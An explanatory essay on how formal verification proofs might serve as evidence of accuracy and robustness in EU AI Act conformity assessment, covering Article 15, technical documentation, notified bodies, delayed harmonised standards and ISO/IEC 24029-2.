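# Formal verification as evidence in EU AI Act conformity assessment

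## What the AI Act asks of high-risk systems, and what formal verification is

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its strictest product requirements fall on high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores people for credit. Whoever puts such a system on the market must first show that it meets those requirements, which include accuracy and robustness. The usual way to show this is to test the system on many examples. Formal verification instead uses mathematical or automated reasoning to prove that a system satisfies a precisely stated property for every input in a defined set. Whether such a proof counts as evidence under the Act depends as much on EU product law as on the mathematics.

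### The Act as product-safety law

The Act follows the pattern of older EU law on goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Legislators set general requirements, the maker shows that its product meets them before selling it, and public authorities police the market afterwards. Most products do not need a government licence before they go on sale, so the process depends heavily on the maker's own evidence.

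The AI Act puts that burden on the provider. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as any person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether for money or free of charge. A bank that hires a contractor to build a scoring model and runs it under the bank's own name is therefore the provider. If the bank instead bought a finished product and used it, it would be a deployer, with separate duties.

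According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, an AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. The first route covers a system that is a product, or a safety component of a product, under one of the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act, if that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives robot-assisted surgery as an example. The second route covers uses listed in Annex III under eight sensitive areas, including exam scoring, CV sorting, credit scoring and remote biometric identification. A system with an Annex III use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but it is always high-risk if it profiles people. To help providers classify their products, the Commission drafted *Guidelines on the classification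 of high-risk AI systems* with practical examples, and took comments on them until 23 July 2026.

Most AI is not high-risk, and much of it faces no requirements under the Act. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* put that share at 85 per cent, an estimate from the preparation of the original proposal.

### From requirement to CE marking

Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Those requirements cover risk management, data quality, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight and, under Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Depending on the system, the provider carries out the assessment alone or brings in a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state designates for the task. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, the provider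 works alone in seven of the eight Annex III areas, all except biometrics. The provider then uses the CE marking to declare that the system conforms.

The requirements are broad, and harmonised standards are meant to make them concrete. These are European technical standards written at the Commission's request. For the AI Act, the Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. Providers don't have to follow the standards. But once the Commission has cited a standard in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, a system that follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means it is legally presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers, and only those (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 40*). The Commission describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, since a public authority that doubts the system must then show that it does not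 conform. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note that its staff keep up to date, reports that only one of the requested standards, on quality management, had been published by October 2026.

A company that sells credit-scoring software to banks is the provider, and Annex III makes its product high-risk. In outline, the company designs the software to meet the requirements, sets out its evidence in the technical documentation, assesses the system itself and affixes the CE marking. If it followed a cited standard on accuracy, the software is presumed to meet that requirement, and a national authority that later suspects the scores are unreliable has to overcome the presumption. If it followed no standard, it may still sell the software, but its evidence has to persuade the authority without that presumption.

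### Article 15 in plain words

Mathematical proof is most obviously relevant to Article 15 of the Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the basic rule is that providers must design and develop high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle.

The article sets no minimum level of accuracy. It requires accuracy to be "appropriate" but does not define the word. The provider must declare in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and the metrics used to measure it. A credit-scoring company, for example, might report how often its model correctly identifies borrowers who later default.

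To be robust, high-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings, particularly when the system interacts with people or other systems. The article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve this. It also requires providers of systems that keep learning after sale to guard against feedback loops, in which a system's own biased outputs become the data it learns from next.

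To meet the cybersecurity requirement, a high-risk system must withstand outsiders who try to exploit its weaknesses to alter its use, outputs or performance. Besides ordinary hacking, the article lists attacks specific to AI. An attacker can tamper with the training data (data poisoning) or with ready-made components used in training (model poisoning), or can craft an input that causes the model to make a mistake (an adversarial example). Much of the research on proofs about AI models concerns the kind of small input changes that can produce adversarial examples.

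Article 15 does not mention testing or proof. It instructs the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, and leaves the choice of evidence open. Lawyers and computer scientists have criticized this vagueness. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identified legal challenges and shortcomings in the robustness and cybersecurity provisions, which they thought earlier scholarship had largely overlooked. Before formal verification can prove that a system is "as resilient as possible", as Article 15 requires, someone must turn that phrase into a statement with definite inputs, outputs and limits.

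### When the rules apply

High-risk systems do not yet have to meet any of these requirements. The rules were originally due to apply to Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 and to Annex I products a year later. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed those dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. It appeared in the Official Journal nine days before the first original date. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same new dates. The amendment's preamble attributes the delay to the late arrival of standards and guidance and the slow establishment of national authorities.

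The postponement covers the classification rules, the requirements themselves and the duties of providers and deployers, but not the rest of the chapter on high-risk systems. The rules on notified bodies have applied since August 2025, and those on standards and conformity assessment since August 2026, so the rules for judging evidence apply before anyone has to produce it. Systems already on the market when the requirements start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

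The amendment left the wording of Article 15 alone, but it changed what surrounds the article in three places that matter here:

- Software that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar purposes unrelated to safety no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.
- Machinery has moved to a part of Annex I where the Act's requirements do not apply directly. The Commission has to write corresponding requirements into the EU's machinery regulation instead, to apply by 2 August 2028. An AI safety component in a factory robot will therefore meet the substance of Article 15 by way of another law.
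- The Act now repeats a rule from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, under which a high-risk system that fulfils that law's conditions counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes more cosmetic than real and argued that they mainly gave Brussels more time. That is about right for the accuracy and robustness requirements. Providers of Annex III systems gained sixteen months, but the requirements are no more specific than before.

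### A test and a proof

Suppose the credit-scoring company's model takes two numbers, yearly income up to 100,000 euros and existing debt up to 50,000 euros, both in whole euros. The company wants to show that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score if debt stays the same. It could take 1,000 applications, raise the income in each, and check whether the score falls. But income and debt can combine in about five billion ways, so the test covers only one starting combination in every five million. Even if no score falls, the company can't rule out failures in untested cases, though it can estimate how rare they are likely to be if it chose the applications at random.

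A proof would establish the claim for all five billion combinations at once, because it is based on the model's arithmetic instead of on running the model case by case. The company first has to write a specification, which states exactly what it wants to prove and for which inputs. Here the specification is the claim about income and score, together with the two ranges. If the claim is false, the attempt to prove it may produce a counterexample, which is an applicant whose score drops when the income rises. The company then has a specific fault to repair.

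The proof doesn't cover an applicant who earns 150,000 euros, because the specification stopped at 100,000. It also doesn't show that the scores predict who will repay a loan. A model that gave every applicant the same score would pass, since its score never falls, but it would be useless to a bank. The proof applies only to one exact version of the model, so if the company retrains the model on new data, it has to do the proof again. The Act has a loosely similar rule for the assessment as a whole, requiring a new conformity assessment when a system already assessed is substantially modified.

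Real systems are rarely this small. Even a low-resolution photograph contains thousands of numbers, with far too many possible combinations of values to test them all. This makes a proof more attractive but also much harder to obtain.

### Three questions in one

To ask whether formal verification can be evidence of conformity is to ask three things at once.

Whether a provider may file a proof as evidence depends on the Act's rules on documentation and assessment, and on whether those rules require or exclude particular methods.

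A presumption of conformity comes from following a cited standard, regardless of how strong the evidence is mathematically. Even a flawless proof therefore earns no presumption on its own. It could help to earn one only if a cited standard required such a proof or accepted it as a way of meeting one of its clauses.

A formal proof shows only that a system meets its specification. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and the greatest possible resilience, so someone has to make a separate, non-mathematical argument that meeting the specification satisfies those requirements, or a useful part of them.

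The answers can differ for the same proof. The credit-scoring company might include its result about income in the technical documentation without objection, but the result would bring no presumption of conformity, because no cited standard mentions such proofs, and it would address only a small part of Article 15. Conversely, a future robustness standard might require only tests on a fixed set of inputs, and a system that passed them could be presumed to conform even though a verification tool would find a counterexample within minutes.

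## What the Act's text accepts as evidence of conformity

The AI Act's rules on what a provider must show are spread across its articles on risk management, documentation, quality management, standards and assessment procedure, and three of its annexes. No article deals specifically with evidence, and none of these provisions mentions formal verification. Several mention testing, and the main difficulty is deciding how far that term excludes other kinds of evidence.

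### The duty to test

Article 9 requires every provider to run a risk management system, a continuous process of identifying hazards, estimating their severity and reducing them. It also contains the Act's general duty to test. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, tests help the provider choose suitable measures against risk and must ensure that the system performs consistently and meets all the requirements for high-risk systems, including accuracy and robustness. The provider may test at any point in development but must test before sale, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose.

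A credit-scoring company might decide before testing that its model must flag at least 80 per cent of the borrowers who later default, and that its sample must be large enough to support that figure with 95 per cent confidence. Because the company has to fix the threshold first, it can't choose a convenient one after seeing the results. The Act doesn't define "probabilistic threshold", which could refer to the failure rate, the confidence in the estimate, or both.

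A proof takes no account of how often each input occurs, so on its own it can't show that a model catches 80 per cent of defaulters in a real population. Another part of Article 9, which doesn't mention tests, leaves room for proofs. It requires the provider to eliminate or reduce identified risks through design as far as technically feasible, and the risk that remains from each hazard must be acceptable. If the hazard is that a rise in income lowers someone's score, a proof that this can't happen within the stated ranges is about the most direct evidence a provider could offer that it has eliminated the hazard.

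### What goes into the file

The provider records its evidence in the technical documentation that Article 11 requires. The Digital Omnibus widened the concessions for smaller companies, which may use a simplified form that notified bodies must accept. The documentation must still "demonstrate" compliance and give authorities and notified bodies the information they need to assess it.

Annex IV sets the minimum contents. On the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, these entries matter most for proofs:

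- Point 2(g) covers validation and testing procedures, the data used, and the metrics for accuracy and robustness, with test logs and with test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed.
- Point 4 requires an explanation of why the performance metrics are appropriate for this particular system.
- Point 7 requires a list of the cited harmonised standards that the provider applied or, if it applied none, a detailed description of how it met the requirements instead.

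A proof fits most naturally under point 7 of Annex IV. It could also go under point 2(g) as a validation procedure, but a provider with only proofs would have no test logs to include there. Annex IV's opening words limit the list to what is "applicable to the relevant AI system", but that limit doesn't excuse the missing logs, because Article 9 makes testing applicable to every high-risk system. For a proof to be useful to a reader of the file, the entry would need to include the specification, the exact version of the model, the verification tool and its settings, and the tool's output. Annex IV already requires the provider to identify the system's version and, where appropriate, to specify its input data.

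Article 17 also requires a quality management system, a written set of company procedures. Its wording is broader than Article 9's and appears in the law firm Osborne Clarke's mark-up of the full amended Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The procedures must cover "examination, test and validation" before, during and after development, and state how often each takes place. If the company doesn't apply the relevant harmonised standards in full, it must also set down the means it will use instead.

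A provider could therefore commit in writing to repeating a proof after every retraining. This might be especially useful for systems that keep learning after sale. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications, so they don't trigger a new assessment. However, Annex IV requires the provider to describe the technical solutions that will keep the system compliant as it changes. Checking each update against the same specification before release is one plausible solution, at least for the property in the specification.

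### Who examines the evidence

Article 43 determines which conformity assessment procedure applies. For two groups of systems, this depends partly on harmonised standards or on common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself when standards are missing.

| System | Procedure | Outside assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as credit scoring and recruitment | Internal control (Annex VI) | None |
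| Biometrics, where the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | Provider chooses Annex VI or Annex VII | Only under Annex VII |
| Other biometrics | Annex VII | Notified body, or a public authority for police, immigration and asylum systems |
| Products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts | The procedure in the product's own law, plus parts of Annex VII | Usually a notified body |

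Under internal control, the provider checks its quality management system against Article 17 and its technical documentation against the requirements. It also confirms that its development process and its monitoring after sale match that documentation. Nobody outside the company sees the evidence unless an authority later asks for it, so an employee of the credit-scoring company will be the first to decide whether a proof is good evidence.

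Missing standards change the procedure for biometric systems. Article 43, as reproduced on rgpd.com, lists four situations in which the provider cannot choose its procedure and must use a notified body: no standards or common specifications exist; the provider has applied a standard only in part or not at all; the provider has not applied common specifications that do exist; or the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, in which case the notified body is needed only for the restricted part. No standard on accuracy or robustness has been cited yet, so every biometric provider would have to use a notified body if the rules applied today.

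Products under Section A of Annex I follow the procedures in their own laws, which vary widely. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues at the German Accreditation Body mapped these procedures product by product in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026). Most of the laws draw on eight standard modules, several of which include no audit of the maker's quality management system. Jacobs and colleagues argued that a one-off inspection of a learning or opaque system is inconclusive unless someone also examines the organisation behind it and monitors the system in use. A proof addresses part of that concern because it can establish how an opaque model behaves over a defined set of inputs, but not how the model will behave after it changes.

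The same paper objected to the Commission's draft of the Omnibus, which added the missing audit but deleted the rules under which a notified body examines and tests the AI system itself. Under the draft, nobody outside the company would have had to examine the system if the product was assessed only through quality assurance. The final text added the audit and kept those rules, so the powers described below also apply when a notified body assesses an Annex I product.

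A provider that replaces part of a standard with a proof may lose the option of assessing itself. The biometric provider that substitutes its own proof for a standard's robustness clause has applied the standard only in part, so it must go to a notified body. Some product laws let manufacturers assess themselves if they follow harmonised standards, but under the amended Article 43 they keep that option only if they have also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. They would lose it if they replaced one of those clauses with a proof. The credit-scoring company assesses itself whether or not it uses a proof in place of a clause.

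### What a notified body can demand

A notified body starts by examining the provider's technical documentation. Under the rules on the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data where its task requires it. It may require the provider to supply "further evidence" or carry out further tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself, as appropriate. After issuing a certificate, it audits the provider periodically and may test the system again.

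The notified body can access the trained model and its relevant parameters only if it needs them to assess conformity, has exhausted all other reasonable means and found them insufficient, and makes a reasoned request. EU law on trade secrets and intellectual property still applies.

This order suits tests much better than proofs. A model's parameters, often called weights, are the numbers set in training that determine what it computes. A tester doesn't need them and can simply submit inputs and read the outputs, but a verification tool usually has to analyze the calculation itself, so it needs the weights from the start. A notified body that wants to repeat a provider's proof, or search for a counterexample the provider missed, therefore can't insist on getting the weights until it has tried everything else, and it never reaches that stage if ordinary tests satisfy it.

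Annex VII does not prevent a provider from volunteering the weights, and a provider that relies on a proof has good reason to, because an assessor who can't check the proof may reasonably give it little credit and ask for tests instead. As a compromise, the notified body could use its power to require further evidence and ask the provider to prove the property again for a wider range of inputs, with the weights staying on the provider's computers. But the notified body would then have to trust the provider to have run the verification tool properly.

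Some providers don't have the weights either. A company that builds a high-risk system on another firm's model and reaches that model only over the internet can test the model but usually can't run a verification tool on it. Under Article 25, the two companies must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully. In the 2026 amendment, the European Union added fines for breaching this duty but didn't specify whether technical access includes weights. A supplier that wants to keep the weights secret can argue that access for testing is enough, because testing is what Article 9 requires.

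### May a proof replace a test?

On the most generous reading, the Act admits any suitable evidence, so a provider may file a proof. The best argument for this reading is that the Act defines conformity assessment as "the process of demonstrating" whether a system meets the requirements, without listing methods (the definition is reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VII* page). Annex IV also sets a minimum for the documentation but no maximum, and Annex VII mentions further evidence separately from further tests, which would be odd if only tests counted as evidence.

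A provider may file a proof, and it is hard to find any wording in the Act that would let an assessor refuse to look at a relevant one. That permission has limited value, though, because no provision obliges the assessor to be persuaded by the proof, and the provider must still supply everything else in Annex IV.

A provider could make the bolder claim that a proof may replace a test. The Act defines "testing data" and testing in real-world conditions, but not testing in general, so the provider could argue that the word should be interpreted according to its purpose. Article 9 requires tests in order to ensure consistent performance and compliance, and a proof ensures a precisely stated property more firmly than testing any sample can. With some effort, a proof can also be made to fit the wording about thresholds. The metric is the share of inputs in the specified set for which the property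 holds, the threshold is 100 per cent, and the proof shows that the model reaches it.

The rest of Article 9 goes against this ingenious argument. Providers must test before sale "in any event", with no exception for systems they have checked by other means. Tests must also help identify the right measures against risk, which includes finding problems nobody thought to specify, whereas a proof covers only the property someone specified. Tests have to address the whole system's compliance with every requirement, while a typical proof covers one property of one model within that system. It is also hard to call 100 per cent of a fixed set a probabilistic threshold, since no probability is involved.

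A proof can still justify running fewer tests, because Article 9 doesn't fix how many test cases each property needs. Suppose the credit-scoring company had planned to check on 1,000 applications that a higher income never lowers a score, and then proves it for all five billion combinations. It can defend dropping most of those 1,000 cases, but it would be wise to keep some to confirm that the software it sells behaves like the model it verified.

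The cautious reading, that a proof can only supplement tests, has the clearest support in the text. Article 9 requires tests against probabilistic thresholds, and Annex IV requires records of those tests. A notified body that is dissatisfied with the provider's tests must run its own, even if the technical documentation includes proofs.

The Act doesn't rank kinds of evidence, so for a particular property a formal proof may be the main evidence and the tests a formality. A proof can also be part of a test. Researchers often measure certified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and for which a tool has proved that no change within a given distance alters the result. A provider could set a minimum certified accuracy in advance, say 90 per cent, and then measure it on a random sample. This would meet Article 9's requirement to test against a prior metric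 and a probabilistic threshold, and every input counted towards the total would have its own proof.

The Act is best read as letting a provider file a proof and rely on it heavily for the property it covers, while still requiring the provider to test the system. No authority has had to decide this yet, because the requirements don't apply before December 2027.

### Standards and the presumption of conformity

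A provider that departs from a harmonised standard has to describe its own solution in detail and show that the system meets the Act's requirement. It doesn't have to show that the solution is as good as the standard. The same applies to a provider with no cited standard to follow, as is currently the case for accuracy and robustness. A proof can be part of the evidence, together with the argument that links the proved property to Article 15.

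Article 41 is stricter about common specifications. The Commission may adopt them if the standards organisations refuse its request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate, and no suitable standard is likely to appear in the Official Journal within a reasonable time. A system that follows them gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a harmonised standard. A provider that doesn't follow them must "duly justify" that its own solutions meet the requirements to at least an equivalent level, in the wording Osborne Clarke reproduces.

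That comparison could be difficult when the provider's evidence is a proof. Suppose a common specification required a model to keep 95 per cent of its accuracy on images with realistic camera noise, and a provider instead offered a proof that, for particular images, no change below a certain size alters the output. The proof covers every small change to those images, whereas the noise test covers a sample of larger changes. Neither result implies the other, so the provider would need a further argument to show equivalence, or would have to run the noise test as well.

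According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standards, conformity assessment, certificates, registration* page, Article 40 also gives the presumption of conformity to systems that conform with only "parts" of a standard, as far as those parts cover the requirement. The credit-scoring company could follow a future standard's clauses on accuracy and use its own tests and proofs as evidence of robustness.

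A market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products after sale, can question either part. It can obtain the documentation and data sets, and also the source code if these and its own checks prove insufficient. The Act's rule on source code doesn't mention trained parameters, although Annex VII does, so an authority that wanted to repeat a proof would probably have to use its general powers to demand technical information. The Commission's AI Office supervises many of the systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. Its legal basis is clearer, because the European Union gave it an express power in 2026 to order access to them.

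If a system has passed every test in a cited robustness standard and an authority's verification tool then finds a counterexample, the counterexample alone doesn't defeat the presumption of conformity. The authority has to show that the system fails the legal requirement. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of robustness, which a single odd input may not disprove. Many failures under ordinary conditions would be much harder for the provider to justify. The authority may also conclude that the standard was at fault, because Article 79 lists shortcomings in standards among the possible reasons for a finding of non-compliance.

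Under Article 82, an authority that finds that a system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights can order the provider to address it, even if the system meets every requirement. Jacobs and colleagues also warn that the CE marking doesn't protect a company against product liability. The presumption of conformity helps little in either situation because the dispute is about the harm itself. A proof will help the provider only if its specification covered the failure that caused the harm.

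## What the draft standards and official guidance say about formal methods

A proof can lead to a presumption of conformity only through a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal, and the EU has no such standard yet for accuracy or robustness. The committee responsible for these standards opened its current projects on both subjects only in August 2026. For now, the best indications of how formal methods will be treated are the Commission's instructions to that committee, a 2023 international standard and a guide by Spain's AI supervisor.

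### What the Commission asked for

The European Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, before the Act was final, in a request known as M/593. Two years later it replaced that request with an amended version, M/613 (*Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request*, 2025). M/613 covers ten subjects and treats accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity separately.

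The Commission wrote only two sentences on robustness. They require the standard to set specifications that "comprehensively cover all elements referred to in Article 15(4)", which covers errors, faults, fail-safe plans and feedback loops. The Commission named no metric, minimum level or method. For cybersecurity, it similarly referred to Article 15(5), which deals with attacks.

Adversarial examples appear in Article 15(5), so they belong to the cybersecurity standard, while accidental disturbances such as sensor noise belong to the robustness standard. A proof of local robustness shows that no input change within a certain distance alters the output, whether an attacker or a faulty sensor caused the change, so one proof could be evidence under both standards. Both standards could also omit such proofs if each group of drafters leaves the matter to the other, although the Commission told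 CEN and CENELEC to keep the three subjects coherent.

The Commission gave fuller instructions on accuracy. It defined accuracy as the system's capability to perform the task for which it was designed, and warned against confusing this with "statistical accuracy", only one possible metric. A proof could also count towards accuracy under that broad definition. For example, if an insulin pump must keep every dose below a limit, a proof that its controller always does so concerns how well the pump performs its task. But the standard must also require providers to select accuracy metrics, measure them reliably and declare the levels reached, which they can't do without data.

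Several of the general instructions, which apply to all ten subjects, are also relevant to proofs. Where applicable, the standards must include methods for "verification, validation and testing procedures" and objectively verifiable criteria. "Verification" can include formal verification, but engineers also use the word for design reviews and ordinary software checks, so the wording allows proofs but does not require them.

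The standards must also reflect the state of the art, which the Commission defined as technical capability that rests on consolidated findings and is accepted as good practice, not necessarily including research that is still experimental. It is reasonable to argue for proofs in the robustness standard because an international standard on the subject has existed since 2023, and also reasonable to object that the published method isn't yet good practice for the large models in many products. A rule that every provider must prove robustness would be hard to reconcile with the definition. It would be much easier to include proofs as one option, because the Commission also wants the standards to offer a range of technical solutions from which a manufacturer can choose.

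The drafters can't do this with a one-line reference to the international standard. Under the request, a clause that only refers to another standard may not claim to cover the legal requirements which that standard addresses. For a proof to count towards the presumption of conformity, the drafters would have to write the method, or at least the conditions for using it, into the European text.

In *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, said that a robustness standard could build on techniques from ISO and IEC, the two international standards bodies, but probably couldn't list every technique or prescribe how to measure robustness for every system. It said the standard should instead set criteria for choosing robustness measures and conditions for measuring their effect. The JRC also warned that documents containing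 only guidance and recommendations can't support a presumption of conformity. If formal verification appears only in an advisory annex, following that annex won't give a provider this presumption.

### How the accuracy and robustness draft was renumbered

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. It planned a single "AI trustworthiness framework" for five of the ten subjects: logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The committee was "urgently looking for experts" in accuracy and robustness, according to *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, a notice on StandICT.eu, a website for standards experts.

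The committee then divided the framework into parts and combined accuracy and robustness in Part 2, numbered prEN 18229-2 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). Serbia's standards institute, which tracks its national copy of the draft in ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework*, lists a comment period that closed on 6 January 2026 and gives 5 May 2026 for the next step, the end of the committee stage. After that stage, a draft normally goes to public enquiry, when anyone can comment through a national standards body.

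Accuracy and robustness did not keep that number. By July 2026, Luxembourg's official data sheet, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), listed Part 2 as transparency, between logging and human oversight, and had no part on accuracy or robustness. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, in the German standards body's register, lists the two subjects as separate projects for Part 4 and Part 5. It gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for both and lists no draft of either.

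| Part of prEN 18229 | Current subject | Latest register entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging | In development, July 2026 |
| 2 | Transparency (formerly accuracy and robustness) | Draft on sale in Germany, dated January 2027 |
| 3 | Human oversight | In development, July 2026 |
| 4 | Accuracy | Project begun 4 August 2026, no draft listed |
| 5 | Robustness | Project begun 4 August 2026, no draft listed |

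DIN still offers the draft of Part 2 under its old title, "Accuracy and robustness", but the abstract describes a document on the transparency of AI systems. Anyone who orders it to learn about robustness testing will probably get the wrong text. Older guidance can also mislead. In December 2025 Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), told providers that prEN 18229-2 would be the basis for assessing accuracy and robustness, which was correct at the time.

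Although Parts 4 and 5 are new projects, their drafters can presumably reuse much of the joint text. The published scope of Part 4, in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, mentions requirements as well as guidance, so Part 4 should at least avoid the JRC's objection to documents that only give guidance. The scope does not indicate which methods the committee will accept.

The quality management standard is much further along. CEN and CENELEC were about to send it to enquiry in autumn 2025 and had published it as EN 18286:2026 by July 2026. At that pace, they would have to send a robustness draft to enquiry by about spring 2027 to publish it before the December 2027 deadline for Annex III systems. The Commission would still have to assess and cite it.

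EN 18286, the quality management standard, could also affect how providers record and store proofs, who signs them off and when they repeat them. The Commission requested no separate standard on technical documentation and told CEN and CENELEC to cover Article 11 in the other standards, particularly this one.

The text of the request sets CEN and CENELEC a deadline of 31 August 2025, less than ten weeks after the Commission adopted it. The committee's presentation to the member states, which the Council of the EU circulated as *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), gives the deadline as August 2026. The committee has missed both dates for the standards on accuracy and robustness. The request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission will probably have to extend it, as it did in 2025.

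### The fast track

CEN and CENELEC had tried to prevent this delay. In October 2025 their technical boards adopted the exceptional measures described in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then give final comments on each draft before it went to public enquiry. If the enquiry went well, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote that normally follows and publish the standard. They wanted the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

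Several committee members warned that the shortcut could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to *Speed vs Safety* (2025) by the law firm CMS. CMS reported that the affected drafts dealt with trustworthiness, datasets and bias, and told clients to expect late changes and early revisions. CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were temporary and that the enquiry would stay open to everyone.

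The fast track could in effect leave the small drafting group to decide whether the first robustness standard accepts proofs as evidence. When CEN and CENELEC skip the vote, they defer comments from the enquiry to the next version of the standard. Suppose the draft of Part 5 accepts only tests on a fixed set of disturbed inputs, and a verification researcher points out during the enquiry that a proof would be stronger evidence for some systems. If the same rule applies to Part 5, that comment will not change the first edition.

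The fast track has not worked for accuracy and robustness. Ten months after the boards' decision, they had new project numbers but no listed draft.

### Closed drafts and the Official Journal

Outsiders can't easily find out what the drafters are planning. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society group, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and meeting minutes, and argued that a few large companies dominated the work. The Commission replied that it had no record of the experts' employers, and cited a March 2025 committee survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

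The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not satisfied with written answers. In a letter of 30 April 2026, she asked for a meeting about whether the Commission has legal means to require more openness from the standards organisations (Anjinho, 2026). She closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration, according to the Ombudsman's entry for the European Commission's reply. Two days later, the European Ombudsman published *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

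In its reply, the European Commission said drafts stay closed because CEN and CENELEC don't release working documents outside the bodies that take part, and because it doesn't consider a draft part of EU law. A standard becomes part of EU law once the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, and under a 2024 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice the Commission must then disclose it on request. A company deciding now whether to invest in proofs can't read the robustness clauses until the enquiry, unless it joins the work through a national standards body.

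When the Commission wrote that reply, all the standards for the AI Act were still in development, and it had cited none of them. Only EN 18286 had appeared by October 2026, so the Commission can't have cited a standard on accuracy or robustness by then. The Commission also wrote that it wasn't planning common specifications at that stage. It might issue guidance to fill the gap, but guidance brings no presumption of conformity.

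The reply also describes the checklist the Commission will use to judge the finished standards. Tests must be reproducible and show compliance in an objectively verifiable way, and the Commission prefers requirements on the product to requirements on the company's skills. A formal proof suits these criteria because anyone with the same model, specification and tool can repeat it. When Commission officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, one of their main complaints was about the level of detail in the technical requirements. A clause on proofs could draw the same complaint unless it specified the property and the set of inputs precisely.

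### The international standard on formal methods

The European drafters could draw on the international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, Part 2 of *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023). It explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods to prove robustness properties of neural networks, which are models made of many simple calculations arranged in layers. Part 1, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, is an overview of existing ways to assess robustness, and Part 3, on statistical methods, is still a draft.

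ISO/IEC 24029-2 groups what a provider might want to prove under four properties. AESIA explains them in its guide:

- Stability concerns whether the output stays the same, or changes only in a controlled way, as the input varies within a specified set. It suits classification. A credit model is stable around an applicant if its decision stays "approve" whenever the stated income changes by up to 100 euros.
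- Sensitivity concerns how far the output may move when the input changes, usually with a numerical limit. It suits systems that produce a quantity. AESIA gives the example of an AI-controlled insulin pump that must stay within the manufacturer's recommended doses.
- Relevance concerns how much each input contributes to the output, so that a person or a program can check that the model relies on the right factors. Two models can rely on different factors and both be valid, so AESIA wants any comparison of models to include a way to settle disagreements, such as a vote.
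- Reachability concerns systems that act repeatedly in an environment. The provider asks whether the system can arrive at certain states, which may be goals or failures. For a warehouse robot, the failure might be entering an area where people work.

Let f be the model, x₀ a chosen input and D the set of inputs under study. In its strictest form, stability means that f(x) = f(x₀) for every x in D. Sensitivity with a limit δ means that f(x) and f(x₀) differ by at most δ for every x in D. The earlier rule that a higher income must never lower a credit score fits neither definition exactly, because it limits the direction in which the score may move but not the distance. The four properties cover a lot of what engineers mean by robustness, but a provider may have to prove other properties that matter to the people affected.

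A proof is of little use if the domain, the set D, is badly chosen. For a local property, the domain surrounds one input. AESIA's example is a photograph of a car together with every version of it rotated by five degrees, all of which the model must still classify as a car. To prove something about a more complicated perturbation, such as drops of liquid on a camera lens, the provider needs a mathematical function that applies the perturbation and a bounded parameter that controls its strength. For a global property, the domain consists of all valid inputs, so the provider has to state a valid range for each feature. This is easy for income and debt but much harder for a photograph, because a single pixel has no meaning by itself and no one has a formula for all valid pictures of a road.

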